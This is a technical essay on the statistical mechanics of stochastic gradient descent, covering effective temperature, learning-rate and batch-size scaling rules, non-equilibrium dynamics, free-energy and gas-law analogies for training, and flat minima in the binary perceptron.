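To get a temperature, assume that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. Let p(w) be the probability density of a single weight. The slope of the loss carries probability downhill at a rate −L′p, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate −Tp′, with T = ησ²/(2B). In equilibrium the two flows cancel everywhere, so p′/p = −L′/T and

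p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T), with T = ησ²/(2B)

This is the Gibbs distribution with the loss as energy. For η = 0.1, B = 100 and σ² = 1, the temperature T is 0.0005. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, raises T, and the common fraction of 0.9 makes it ten times as high. Jastrzębski and colleagues' printed formula implies a temperature four times too high for their own SDE, but their conclusions depend only on T being proportional to η/B.

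### Runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size

Multiplying η and B by the same factor leaves the SDE unchanged, so two runs that differ only by such a factor should behave alike after the same number of passes through the data. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training VGG11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, and again with both numbers five times as large. The learning curves nearly coincided. Cycling the batch size also had much the same effect as cycling the learning rate over the same range of ratios.

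However, matching learning curves are weak evidence about noise, because one step with learning rate 5η changes the weights about as much as five steps with learning rate η if the gradient barely changes in between, even without noise. Differences between noise levels are more informative. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000. They found that accuracy on held-out images was similar whenever the ratio of learning rate to batch size was the same, and tended to rise with the ratio.

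Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that for a given learning rate η, test accuracy peaks at a batch size proportional to ηN, where N is the number of training examples. If a network generalises best at one noise level, doubling the learning rate should double the best batch size. The factor N appears when the energy is the summed loss, which is N times the average.

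*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) reports that, after equal numbers of updates, small and moderately large batches did substantially better on test data than very large ones, even when the very large batches reached a lower training loss. The comparison held the number of updates equal because large batches allow fewer updates in the same number of passes through the data, which might alone have explained their worse results.

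None of these experiments tests the Gibbs distribution. For any noise covariance C(w), η and B appear in the SDE only as the ratio η/B, so equal ratios should give equal behaviour even if the noise is uneven and has no single temperature.

Engineers use the same relation in the linear scaling rule, raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. In 2017, Priya Goyal and colleagues used it to train a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 images instead of 256, without losing accuracy. They had to raise the learning rate gradually at the start, and accuracy fell with still larger batches. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw a similar limit, which occurred at smaller batch sizes when the training set was smaller. One reason is that for batches drawn without repeats, the noise is proportional to 1/B − 1/N, which reaches zero when the batch is the whole dataset, so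 the ratio η/B overstates the noise well before that point.

### The rule for Adam

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If noise dominates the gradient, the typical size is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so the division scales the average gradient in proportion to √B. After k steps with learning rate η, the average movement is proportional to kη√B and the variance of the random movement to kη². For a fixed number of passes through the data, k is proportional to 1/B, so both quantities stay the same if η is proportional to √B. With 16 times the batch size, SGD needs 16 times the learning rate, but Adam needs only four times.

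Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived this square-root rule from an SDE for Adam and proved that the SDE approximates the real updates when steps are small and noise is much larger than the gradient. They also showed that no such SDE exists when the gradient is much larger than the noise. Their rule also shortens Adam's memory. If the batch grows by a factor κ, a memory coefficient β becomes 1 − κ(1 − β), so 0.9 becomes 0.6 for κ = 4. A coefficient of 0.9 would become negative for κ above 10, so the rule cannot apply unchanged to the usual settings at very large batches.

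In their tests on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 changed test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, image accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, and the perplexity of language models, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by at most 0.5. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules that preserve Adam's memory and noise, with the square-root rule at one end.

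Later tests were less favourable to scaling rules. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tried hundreds of them for Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices at once, with Adam handling the remaining weights. For image classification, the best rule raised the learning rates in proportion to the square root of the batch size. For language models, the best overall rule kept the learning rates unchanged and raised the weight decay. The rule they derived from an SDE was not the best in either case, and for language models it did worse than leaving all the hyperparameters unchanged once batches reached a million tokens.

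### Two directions with different temperatures

Dang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between directions in weight space. The simplest case is a parabola, where we can solve SGD exactly without an SDE. Take one weight with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature, and let c be the variance of the single-example gradients. Each step gives

w_new = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

where the noise ξ has variance c/B. Once training has settled into its stationary distribution, the variance V of the weight is the same before and after each step, so V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²c/B. Solving for V gives

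V = ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh))

A Gibbs distribution at temperature T would have variance T/h, so the temperature of this direction is hV = ηc/(B(2 − ηh)). For small η this is ηc/(2B), as the SDE predicts.

Now take two weights, one with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1, and set c equal to h in each direction. This choice has a theoretical basis. If the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability and the network's probabilities match the data, the gradient covariance equals the Hessian. Huang and Deng caution that a common approximation behind this match can be poor in real networks. For small η the two temperatures are 50η/B and 0.5η/B, so one direction is a hundred times as hot as the other. With B = 100, the exact formula gives:

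| Learning rate η | Temperature at h = 100 (millionths) | Temperature at h = 1 (millionths) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.3 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 526 | 5.0 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50.3 | 199 |
| 0.019 | 190,000 | 95.9 | 1,981 |

The two weights have different temperatures even when the steps are small. At small η, both weights have the same variance, η/(2B), whereas a Gibbs distribution would have a hundred times as much variance in the shallow direction as in the steep one. The weights spread out as if the energy were (w_1² + w_2²)/2, although the loss is 50w_1² + w_2²/2.

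The test proposed in the first section could detect this. Basins A and B in that test also had curvatures of 100 and 1, and the Gibbs distribution predicted a straight line with intercept ln 10, or 2.3. If the noise in each basin is proportional to its curvature, the SDE gives an intercept of ln 100, or 4.6, and the slope depends on the noise at every point between the basins as well as on their difference in loss.

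Dang and colleagues tested whether direction matters in a language model with about 85 million weights in its hidden matrices. Partway through training, they raised the batch size from 128,000 tokens to 2 million and increased the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. This left the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in the 768 steepest directions, about 0.001% of the total, removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap, except near the end of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. Much of the extra loss therefore came from applying the scaling rule to a few steep directions.

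### Motion that never balances

In the two-weight example, no net probability flows between any two configurations, even though there are two temperatures. Physicists call this detailed balance. It usually fails when the noise pushes several weights at once.

Suppose the curvatures are still 100 and 1, but each random kick pushes both weights in the same direction. A kick moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first weight is on the steep slope and returns to zero almost at once, so the path back runs through (0, 1). The opposite kick moves them to (−1, −1), and they return through (0, −1). Both paths turn anticlockwise. The distribution of the weights stays the same over time, but the weights keep circulating in one direction, which never happens in equilibrium.

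Itin (2026) shows in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that the circulation in a quadratic basin with Gaussian noise disappears exactly when the curvature matrix and the noise covariance commute, that is, when they share a set of principal directions.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, treated the general case. They wrote the stationary distribution as exp(−Φ/T) with T = η/(2B) and showed that the potential Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Any distribution can be written this way, so the definition of Φ explains nothing by itself. But they also showed that, under an assumption about the circulating flow, the gradient and the noise covariance determine Φ, which means one can in principle calculate Φ before observing the distribution. Nobody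 can do this for a large network, so its Φ is unknown. The weights are most likely to be where Φ is low, which need not be at a minimum of the loss.

The noise in real networks is very uneven across directions in weight space. In Chaudhari and Soatto's image classifiers, the noise covariance had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so almost all directions had practically no noise. Any network with far more weights than training examples must have a similarly low-rank covariance, because n examples supply at most n independent gradients.

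The noise also depends on position. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to the error on that example, so the noise vanishes where the network fits every example.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation by training a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data and recording its weights after each pass. The weights' movements had slow components, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods, unlike those in a random walk around a minimum. They interpreted this as motion around closed loops. A slow drift would produce similar patterns, so the evidence for loops is indirect.

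Itin tested whether training has a direction in time, using pairs of successive states. He measured the change in curvature along each step, from its start to its end, weighted by the squared step length. Swapping the two states flips the sign of this quantity, so its average would be zero if the motion looked the same forwards and backwards. He found an asymmetry in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is stronger evidence against equilibrium than slow movements, but it does not show that uneven noise is the cause. Finite steps can also break the symmetry, even when they approximate a continuous process that has it.

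### Relations that hold without equilibrium

Some of the physics survives without a Gibbs distribution. In 2018, Sho Yaida derived relations that hold in any stationary state of SGD. The first follows from the fact that the average squared length of the weight vector no longer changes. If g is the batch gradient, a step changes |w|² by −2ηw·g + η²|g|². Setting the average change to zero gives

2⟨w·∇L⟩ = η⟨|g|²⟩

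The relation does not require small steps, Gaussian noise or detailed balance. In the two-weight example at small η, both sides equal 101η/B. The left side is twice the sum of the two temperatures, so the relation determines their sum but not the temperature in each direction.

Applying the same reasoning to the average loss gives a second relation,

⟨|∇L|²⟩ ≈ (η/2)⟨gᵀHg⟩

where H is the Hessian. It is exact for a quadratic loss, and departures from it measure how far the surface is from quadratic. Yaida proposed using the first relation to detect when training has become stationary, so that the learning rate can be lowered.

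The first relation holds in every stationary state, so observing it is not evidence for the energy framing. Itin likewise says that agreement with his own exact identities is a check on the measurements, not a test of a predictive model. His derivations also require a fresh random batch at every step, but practitioners usually shuffle the dataset and go through it in order, so the next batch depends on which examples the network has already seen.

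### The dispute over heavy tails

The SDE assumes that many small random errors add up to Gaussian noise. In 2019, Umut Şimşekli and colleagues reported that gradient noise has heavy tails, with occasional very large values, and proposed modelling it as Lévy noise. Under Lévy noise, a weight can leave a basin in one jump, so how long it stays depends mainly on the basin's width, whereas under Gaussian noise the height of the barrier matters most.

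The measurement was flawed because, as Malladi and colleagues explain, its method was meant for single numbers and can indicate heavy tails for a Gaussian vector. Suppose a gradient has 100 components, 99 with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 100. Each component is Gaussian, but a histogram that pools them shows mostly small values and a few very large ones.

Huang and Deng mention two other explanations for the large values that researchers see: noise whose strength varies with the weights and, in language models, the very uneven frequencies of words. The variance cannot be infinite at fixed weights, because a finite dataset has a largest gradient. It is still an open question whether the average over a realistic batch is close to Gaussian.

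Changing the batch size is one way to test whether gradient noise is Gaussian or Lévy-distributed. Quadrupling the batch size would halve Gaussian noise, but would reduce Lévy noise with a tail index of 1.5 only by a factor of about 1.6.

Malladi and colleagues instead simulated their SDE for Adam with Gaussian noise. The simulation's test accuracy closely matched that of real training. Heavy tails may still be present, but in these experiments they weren't needed to explain how well the network generalised.

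### Escaping from a minimum

Noise matters most for the energy picture when it carries the weights over a barrier. If the noise has one temperature, the average escape time grows as

exp(ΔL/T)

where ΔL is the height of the barrier above the minimum. With ΔL = 0.01 and T = 0.0005, this factor is e^20, or about 500 million. Halving the batch size doubles T and reduces the factor to e^10, or about 22,000.

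Takashi Mori and colleagues found a different law for squared error, where the noise grows with the loss. A simplified version in one dimension shows why. If L is half the mean squared error, the variance of the single-example gradients is roughly 2hL, so the local temperature is about ηhL/B. The weight has to climb through a range of temperatures, and the exponent ΔL/T becomes a sum of small steps dL/T, which adds up to (B/ηh) ln(L_s/L_min). The escape time then grows roughly as

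(L_s/L_min)^(B/(ηh))

where L_s is the loss at the top of the barrier and L_min the loss at the minimum. The ratio of the losses now matters, not their difference.

One minimum might have loss 0.1 and a barrier that reaches 0.2, and another might have loss 0.01 and a barrier that reaches 0.11. Both barriers are 0.1 high, so the first law gives the same factor for both. Under Mori and colleagues' law with B/(ηh) = 10, the factors are 2^10, about 1,000, and 11^10, about 26 billion. The lower minimum is much harder to leave because the noise there is weaker. At a minimum with zero loss there is no noise, so the weights never leave.

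In this derivation, the power law is in the ratio of losses and the learning rate is part of the exponent, although Huang and Deng describe the result as a power law in the learning rate. The logarithm of the escape time is proportional to B/η under both laws, so changing the batch size, as proposed in the barrier-crossing theory of grokking, would not distinguish them. An experimenter would have to compare minima with different losses.

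The curvature h also appears in the exponent, so the weights stay longer in flat minima than in steep ones with the same losses. Mori and colleagues' full formula depends on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum as well.

### When the steps are too large

Even without noise, the continuous-time approximation is accurate only for small steps. Gradient flow follows the discrete steps more closely if the loss L is replaced by L + (η/4)|∇L|², which is a first-order correction in the step size η. For a parabolic loss, this correction raises the curvature from h to h(1 + ηh/2).

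With noise, the energy that describes the spread of the weights has a correction opposite in sign to the one for their average motion. For noise of equal strength in all directions, Itin shows that the spread corresponds to the energy L − (η/4)|∇L|². At ηh = 0.2, the weights return to the minimum as if the curvature were about 10% higher than h, but fluctuate as if it were about 10% lower. So at a finite learning rate, no single energy describes both the average motion and the fluctuations, even in a parabola.

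The corrected flow fails at ηh = 2. It predicts that one step shrinks the distance to the minimum to e^−4 of its previous value, or about 2%. The actual step moves the weight to the same distance on the opposite side, which a smooth flow on a line cannot do because it cannot cross the minimum.

Full-batch training typically brings networks to this point and keeps them hovering there. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2021 and called it the edge of stability. The loss often rises from one step to the next but keeps falling over longer periods. On a parabola, gradient descent would either converge or diverge, so the hovering must come from changes in the curvature.

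Later theory traced it to cubic terms in the loss. Suppose x is the distance from the floor of a valley, and a second weight y sets the valley's curvature. Near the floor, take the loss to be yx²/2 − ay, where a is a positive constant that makes training raise the curvature. The first term is cubic because it multiplies three weights together. Gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − ηy)x and y_new = y + η(a − x²/2)

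With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At y = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude. Once x² exceeds 2a, the curvature y starts to fall. At y = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the oscillations shrink and the curvature can rise again. The curvature keeps returning to 200 even though there is no noise. With infinitely small steps, x would decay to zero and the curvature would keep rising.

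Batch noise usually keeps the curvature below 2/η, as Huang and Deng note. To see why, suppose that all examples have their minimum at the same point but different curvatures, with mean h and variance s². Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 minus η times the batch's average curvature. The average squared distance shrinks only if

η(h + s²/(Bh)) < 2

With s = 5h and B = 25, this limits the mean curvature to 1/η, half the full-batch value. The first term contains η but not B, while the second depends on them only through η/B. Multiplying η and B by the same factor therefore increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so a large enough factor makes training unstable even if the equal-ratio rule worked well for smaller ones.

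## Free-energy and gas-law descriptions of training

Uneven gradient noise rules out a simple Gibbs distribution in the loss, but thermodynamic relations can hold without one. Physicists found the relations between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature long before they understood how its molecules move. Several groups have looked for similar relations between averages over trained weights. Such a relation is evidence only if measurements could have contradicted it, and some published relations follow from a definition or from a symmetry of the network.

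### Measuring free energy and temperature

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each of many fixed learning rates. Normalisation layers made each network's output depend on the direction of its weight vector but not on its length. They rescaled the weight vector to length 1 after every step so that changes in length could not alter the effective step size. A network with 8 channels was too small to fit the training set, but one with 64 could.

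Once a run had settled, they recorded the average training loss U and estimated the entropy S from 1,000 weight vectors along the run. The estimate is a constant plus D times the logarithm of the total length of the links between each vector and its 50 nearest neighbours, where D is the number of weights. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with D, so they assumed only that their estimate follows the true entropy.

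The hypothesis is that SGD minimises the free energy U − TS, where U is the loss, S is the entropy and the temperature T rises with the learning rate. T is defined as dU/dS, the extra loss per unit of extra entropy when the learning rate rises slightly. At that temperature the derivative of U − TS is zero, so each run has the lowest free energy by construction, as long as the curve of loss against entropy bends upwards.

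The upward bend in the plot of loss against entropy was not guaranteed. Suppose three learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If the losses are 0, 1 and 3, then at T = 1.5 the free energies are 0, −0.5 and 0, so the middle run has the lowest. If the losses are 0, 2 and 3, no temperature gives the middle run the lowest free energy, because T would have to be above 2 for it to be lower than the first run's and below 1 for it to be lower than the last's. An upward bend also makes dU/dS rise with the learning rate, so testing whether the temperature is well defined also tests whether it rises with the learning rate.

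After smoothing, both networks passed the test over a middle range of learning rates. Sadrtdinov and colleagues left out the lowest rates, at which runs had not settled, and the highest, at which the weights moved almost at random over the sphere.

But a system with no single temperature can also pass this test. In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures 100 and 1, one direction is a hundred times as hot as the other. At small learning rates the average loss U is 25.25η/B, where B is the batch size, and the entropy S is ln η plus a constant. So dU/dS is 25.25η/B, which rises with η as the hypothesis requires, but is only the average of the two temperatures, 50η/B and 0.5η/B. A temperature calculated from the average gradient noise would have the same value, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. An experimenter would have to measure how much each direction contributes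 to the average loss. In equilibrium every direction contributes T/2, but here the steep one contributes 25η/B and the shallow one 0.25η/B.

At low learning rates the larger network never settled, and its loss and entropy kept falling. Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated a temperature, dU/dS, from the changes during each run and found that it fell steadily towards zero. They suggest that the temperature has a sharp phase transition, below which SGD minimises the loss itself. A simpler explanation is that this temperature goes to zero because the loss does. If the weights' spread and their distance from a zero-loss minimum both shrink in proportion to s, the loss is proportional to s² and the entropy is D ln s plus a constant, so dU/dS = 2U/D.

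Their gradient measurements give more evidence about why the run converges. If a network can fit every example, the full gradient and the typical batch gradient should shrink at the same rate near the minimum. With all 50,000 training images, the batch gradient shrank only as the 0.78 power of the full gradient, so when the full gradient fell 100-fold, the batch gradient fell 36-fold. The exponent approached 1 for smaller training sets. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that even the larger network was not fully overparameterised for the whole dataset.

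### Weight decay as pressure

In a second paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, largely the same group (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) let the length r of the weight vector vary. They add weight decay of strength λ, which pulls the weights towards zero, while gradient noise pushes them outwards. Since the network's output does not depend on r, the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, and a perpendicular step lengthens it.

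Let d be the number of weights and σ² the variance of the batch gradient in each direction at r = 1. Gradients shrink as 1/r, so noise adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² at each step, while weight decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ)

The gas law comes from renaming these quantities:

| Gas | Network |
|---|---|
| Pressure p | Weight decay λ |
| Volume V | r²/2 |
| Temperature T | √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))) |
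| Gas constant R | (d − 1)/2 |

Substituting them into the balance gives pV = RT. The temperature has an independent meaning if the noise is equally strong in all directions, because the direction of the weight vector then follows a Gibbs distribution at temperature T. The volume has no independent meaning, because the researchers chose r²/2 to make the Gibbs free energy, U − TS + pV, lowest at the balanced length. They describe their measurement of r as primarily a sanity check, because the prediction follows from the training equation without any thermodynamics.

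They tested this balance on a thin version of ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of η and λ. The noise σ² depended mainly on the product ηλ. With the measured σ², the formula predicted r closely except when η and λ were large. In that range, the full gradient also lengthens the weight vector noticeably, and including this effect improved the prediction.

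They propose treating the changes in σ² as departures from an ideal gas, with a correction factor like the one physicists use for real gases. Itin calculates the corrections from the curvatures of the loss around a minimum, so his version could turn out to be wrong, whereas a factor fitted to the measured lengths would make the law true by definition. His experiments found limits to the parabolic approximation that this calculation relies on.

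### The entropy relation follows from a symmetry

Thermodynamics also contains Maxwell relations, which connect changes in entropy to changes in quantities that are easier to measure. For these networks the relation becomes

∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2

where each derivative holds the other setting fixed. For the thin ResNet-18 the right-hand side is about 21,846. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fitted a quadratic surface to their noisy entropy estimates and found that the two sides agreed within about 3%. The largest errors were 5.6% for the same architecture on CIFAR-100, and 17.6% and 23.3% for a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

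This looks like strong support for the gas picture, since nobody designed the network to obey it. But the relation follows from two simpler facts. The entropy of the weights is the entropy of their direction plus (d − 1) ln r. According to the balance above, ln r is (ln η − ln λ)/4 plus a term that depends on σ². If the distribution of directions and σ² both depend only on the product ηλ, they contribute equally to the two derivatives and cancel. What remains is

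(d − 1)(1/4 + 1/4) = (d − 1)/2

Itin shows that the dependence on ηλ alone comes from an exact rescaling of training. Suppose a second run starts with weights twice as large and uses four times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. Its gradient is half as large, so the learning rate times the gradient doubles, while ηλ stays the same. With the same batches, its weights are exactly twice those of the first run at every step. If the runs settle into stationary distributions, the second has higher entropy by (d − 1) ln 2, or about 30,284 for the thin ResNet-18. Writing this difference in terms of the two derivatives gives the Maxwell relation again, without using the formula for r.

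The rescaling works for any gradient noise, including uneven noise, and for weights that circulate and never reach equilibrium. So for a fully scale-invariant network, the Maxwell relation restates this rescaling symmetry, and agreement to within 3% mostly shows that the entropy estimates were good and the runs had settled. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute part of the larger errors to changes in noise strength. Poor entropy estimates are a likelier cause, because the symmetry does not require constant noise. The researchers also tested a more ordinary network, in which 1,600 of the 176,152 weights were not scale-invariant. The rescaling is only approximate for that network, and the largest error was 8.6%.

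Other predictions of the gas picture, such as which settings minimise the free energy, do depend on energy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues confirmed these in a simulation with three weights, a known loss and equal noise in all directions. They could not check these predictions in the networks, because uneven noise replaces the loss with a potential nobody knows how to calculate.

### Learning-rate schedules for language models

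A thermodynamic theory would be more useful to practitioners if they could use it to decide how to change the learning rate during training. In 2025, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed "neural thermodynamic laws" for language models, based on an earlier picture of weights drifting along a valley floor while bouncing between its steep sides. They treat the bouncing as heat. For small steps, the bouncing in a steep direction adds ηc/(4B) to the loss, where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and c is the variance of the single-example gradients in that direction. A higher learning rate speeds up the drift but increases this added loss, so the question is how fast to lower the rate near the end of training.

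We can calculate the fastest way to remove the extra loss. Let E be the extra loss in one steep direction with curvature h. A small step changes E by −2ηhE + η²hc/(2B), so the best learning rate at each moment is 2BE/c. Following this rule gives, after k steps,

η_k = 1/(1/η_0 + hk)

where η_0 is half the rate before the decay began. With η_0 = 0.0005, the rate should halve after 20 steps if h = 100, but only after 2,000 steps if h = 1. No single schedule is best for a network with many different curvatures. The calculation needs only the variance of SGD in a parabola, not entropy or free energy.

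*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct tests on language models with 93 and 170 million weights. Its theory gives each basin a free energy of L_min + (T/2) ln det H, where H is the Hessian at the minimum. This extends the first section's two-basin formula to many weights. Because T is proportional to η/B, dividing the learning rate by 16 should have the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16.

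They made each of these changes after 10 billion tokens of training, and in a third run they changed both by a factor of 4. The three loss curves nearly coincided. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a clearly different curve.

The prediction could have failed, but it requires only that the noise level depend on η/B, not that there be a free energy. Its success with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, is more surprising. Under the square-root rule for Adam, which assumes that noise dominates the gradient, the 16-fold larger batch should have given the same curve as the 4-fold lower learning rate, but the two curves differed.

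The evidence for the free-energy description is weaker. After 20,480 steps, large-batch training had reached a lower loss and small-batch training had reached a wider basin, as the formula suggests. But the run with the largest batches had processed 16 times as many tokens as the run with the smallest, which could explain its lower loss. The formula also assumes that the weights have had time to move between basins and reach equilibrium.

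Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training. In their test, this reached nearly the same loss as large batches throughout, while using about a quarter of the tokens. Runs in which they enlarged the batch at different times all ended up on the same loss curve, and they say their theory cannot fully explain this.

Their advice on warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, is based on the curvature of the loss rather than on free energy. The largest curvature is very high just after training starts, and the learning rate has to stay below a limit inversely proportional to it. They therefore expected higher peak rates to need proportionally longer warm-ups. This held for peak rates from 2^−11 to 2^−8, but the best warm-up for 2^−7 was no longer than the best one for 2^−8.

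### Mean-field Langevin dynamics

Free energy describes training exactly if the programmer adds equally strong noise in every direction and takes very small steps. Even then, how long the weights take to reach the Gibbs distribution is an open question, since barriers in the loss landscape can make this time exponentially long.

Mathematicians have an answer for networks with one very wide hidden layer. If the output is an average over the hidden neurons, a distribution μ over the weights of a single neuron describes the whole network in the limit of infinite width. The weights θ of each neuron follow

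dθ = −∇u(θ; μ) dt + √(2T) dW

where u(θ; μ) measures how the loss, including a penalty on large weights, changes if neurons with weights θ become slightly more common. Every neuron affects the others through μ. These mean-field Langevin dynamics steadily lower the free energy L(μ) − TS(μ).

The loss is usually not convex in the weights, but it can be convex in the distribution μ. Averaging two distributions averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors. Adding the entropy term then gives a free energy with exactly one minimum. In 2022, Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Taiji Suzuki, and independently Lénaïc Chizat, proved that the excess free energy falls at least as fast as exp(−2αTt), where α measures how well noise mixes the weights of one neuron.

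α can be tiny at low temperature. A standard estimate of it contains the factor exp(−b/T), where b is the range of u without the weight penalty. With b = 1, this factor is about one in 22,000 at T = 0.1 and one in 485 million at T = 0.05. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it requires noise quite unlike that of SGD.

Noise in the labels can also lead to a free energy, one that depends on the function the network computes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, describe each possible change to the function by the speed m at which training corrects errors in it and by an entropy cost b, which is low if many weight settings produce the change. Its contribution to the free energy is

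(σ²/2) ln(1/m + b)

where σ² is the noise level. Suppose two changes have costs of 1 and 4, and training can correct one at speed 4 and the other at speed 1. Giving the higher speed to the cheaper change makes the sum of the logarithms ln 6.25, while the opposite choice gives ln 8.5. The free energy therefore favours fast learning of functions that many weight settings can produce. This preference should grow with the noise and disappear without it, so an experimenter could test it by varying the label noise.

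### Bounds from the second law

The second law of thermodynamics gives guarantees that hold before equilibrium. In a Markov process, where the next state depends only on the present one, the KL divergence of the current distribution from the stationary one never increases. Suppose the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution p_0, and a matching weight penalty makes the stationary distribution proportional to p_0 exp(−L/T). Comparing the divergences at the start and at time t gives

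KL(p_t, p_0) ≤ (⟨L⟩_0 − ⟨L⟩_t)/T

where the brackets are average losses at those times. The distribution of the weights can move away from where it began only in proportion to the loss it has shed, divided by the temperature. The bound does not depend on the number of weights or the training time.

In 2025, Itamar Harel and colleagues used this idea to bound the gap between training and test error. For n examples, the gap is at most about √(⟨L⟩_0/(nT)), plus a small term for the confidence level. With an initial loss of 1, 50,000 examples and T = 0.0005, this is 0.2. A network trained on random two-class labels would have a test error of 50%, so at this temperature its training error could not fall much below 30%, whatever its size. Ordinary training often fits random labels perfectly, so it must behave very differently from Langevin dynamics at this temperature. At T = 1/n, the temperature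 of the Bayesian posterior, the bound is 1, which any gap satisfies.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to prove that noisy training of deep networks reaches a low loss. How fast the loss falls depends on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares how the weights affect the outputs on different training examples. Training can stall if the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix gets close to zero. Many earlier proofs prevented this by keeping the weights near their starting point. Tsipory and colleagues instead show that if a small eigenvalue is improbable enough at the start, it remains improbable throughout training.

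At low temperature, their inequality bounds the later probability of such an event by roughly a constant times its initial probability raised to the power T. With T = 1/50,000, keeping the later probability below 1% requires an initial probability of about 10^−100,000. Only a very wide network makes the event that unlikely at initialisation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires a temperature below λ_1/n and a width of at least n/(λ_1T), where n is the number of training examples and λ_1 measures how distinct their inputs are. Even with λ_1 = 1, a dataset of 50,000 examples requires about 2.5 billion neurons in each layer. The theorem also assumes squared error, a single output, infinitely small steps and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

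The two guarantees also apply at different temperatures. The convergence theorem needs T below about 1/n, while the generalisation bound is useful only when T is well above 1/n. Ordinary SGD with fresh random batches is also a Markov process, so the second law still applies to it. But extending either guarantee to SGD would require knowing its stationary distribution, which nobody can calculate for a large network.

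## Flat minima, volume and generalisation

Researchers often use free-energy accounts of training to try to explain why networks with far more weights than examples still do well on new data. The usual argument combines three claims: wide basins fill more of weight space than narrow ones, gradient noise steers training towards the larger volume, and networks from wide basins make fewer errors on new inputs. Each claim could be true without the others, and different experiments test them.

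Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise well. At a flat minimum, one can round the weights coarsely without spoiling the fit, so the network has a short description and is less likely to overfit. Interest revived in 2017, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that large batches tended to produce both sharper minima and higher test error. Batch size changed along with sharpness, so one cannot conclude from this finding alone that sharpness caused the higher error.

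### Dense clusters in the binary perceptron

The volume argument is easiest to check in the binary perceptron, where volume is a count. Almost all solutions below its capacity of 0.833 random patterns per weight are isolated. Huang and colleagues point out that an algorithm Kim and Roche published in 1998 still finds solutions efficiently when there are few enough patterns per weight. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) recounts how physicists wrongly predicted, because almost all solutions are isolated, that finding any would be hard.

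*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four other algorithms that do much better, reaching 0.69 to 0.75 patterns per weight in a time that grows almost linearly with the size of the problem. By contrast, *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) notes that Monte Carlo searches obeying detailed balance get stuck.

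Baldassi and colleagues explained the difference by counting each solution's neighbours. Let n(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from solution w in a fraction d of the N weights. The local entropy of w is

(1/N) ln n(w, d)

The usual zero-temperature calculation counts every solution equally. A modified calculation weights each solution w by n(w, d)^y, where n(w, d) is the number of neighbouring solutions and d sets the distance. At y = 0 this is the usual count, and a large y picks out the solutions with the most neighbours.

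There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to flip ten of 1,000 weights. Almost certainly none of these changes turns a typical solution into another solution, but nearly all of them do when the starting solution is in the core of a dense cluster. Such clusters contain a vanishingly small share of all solutions, so counting all solutions equally misses them.

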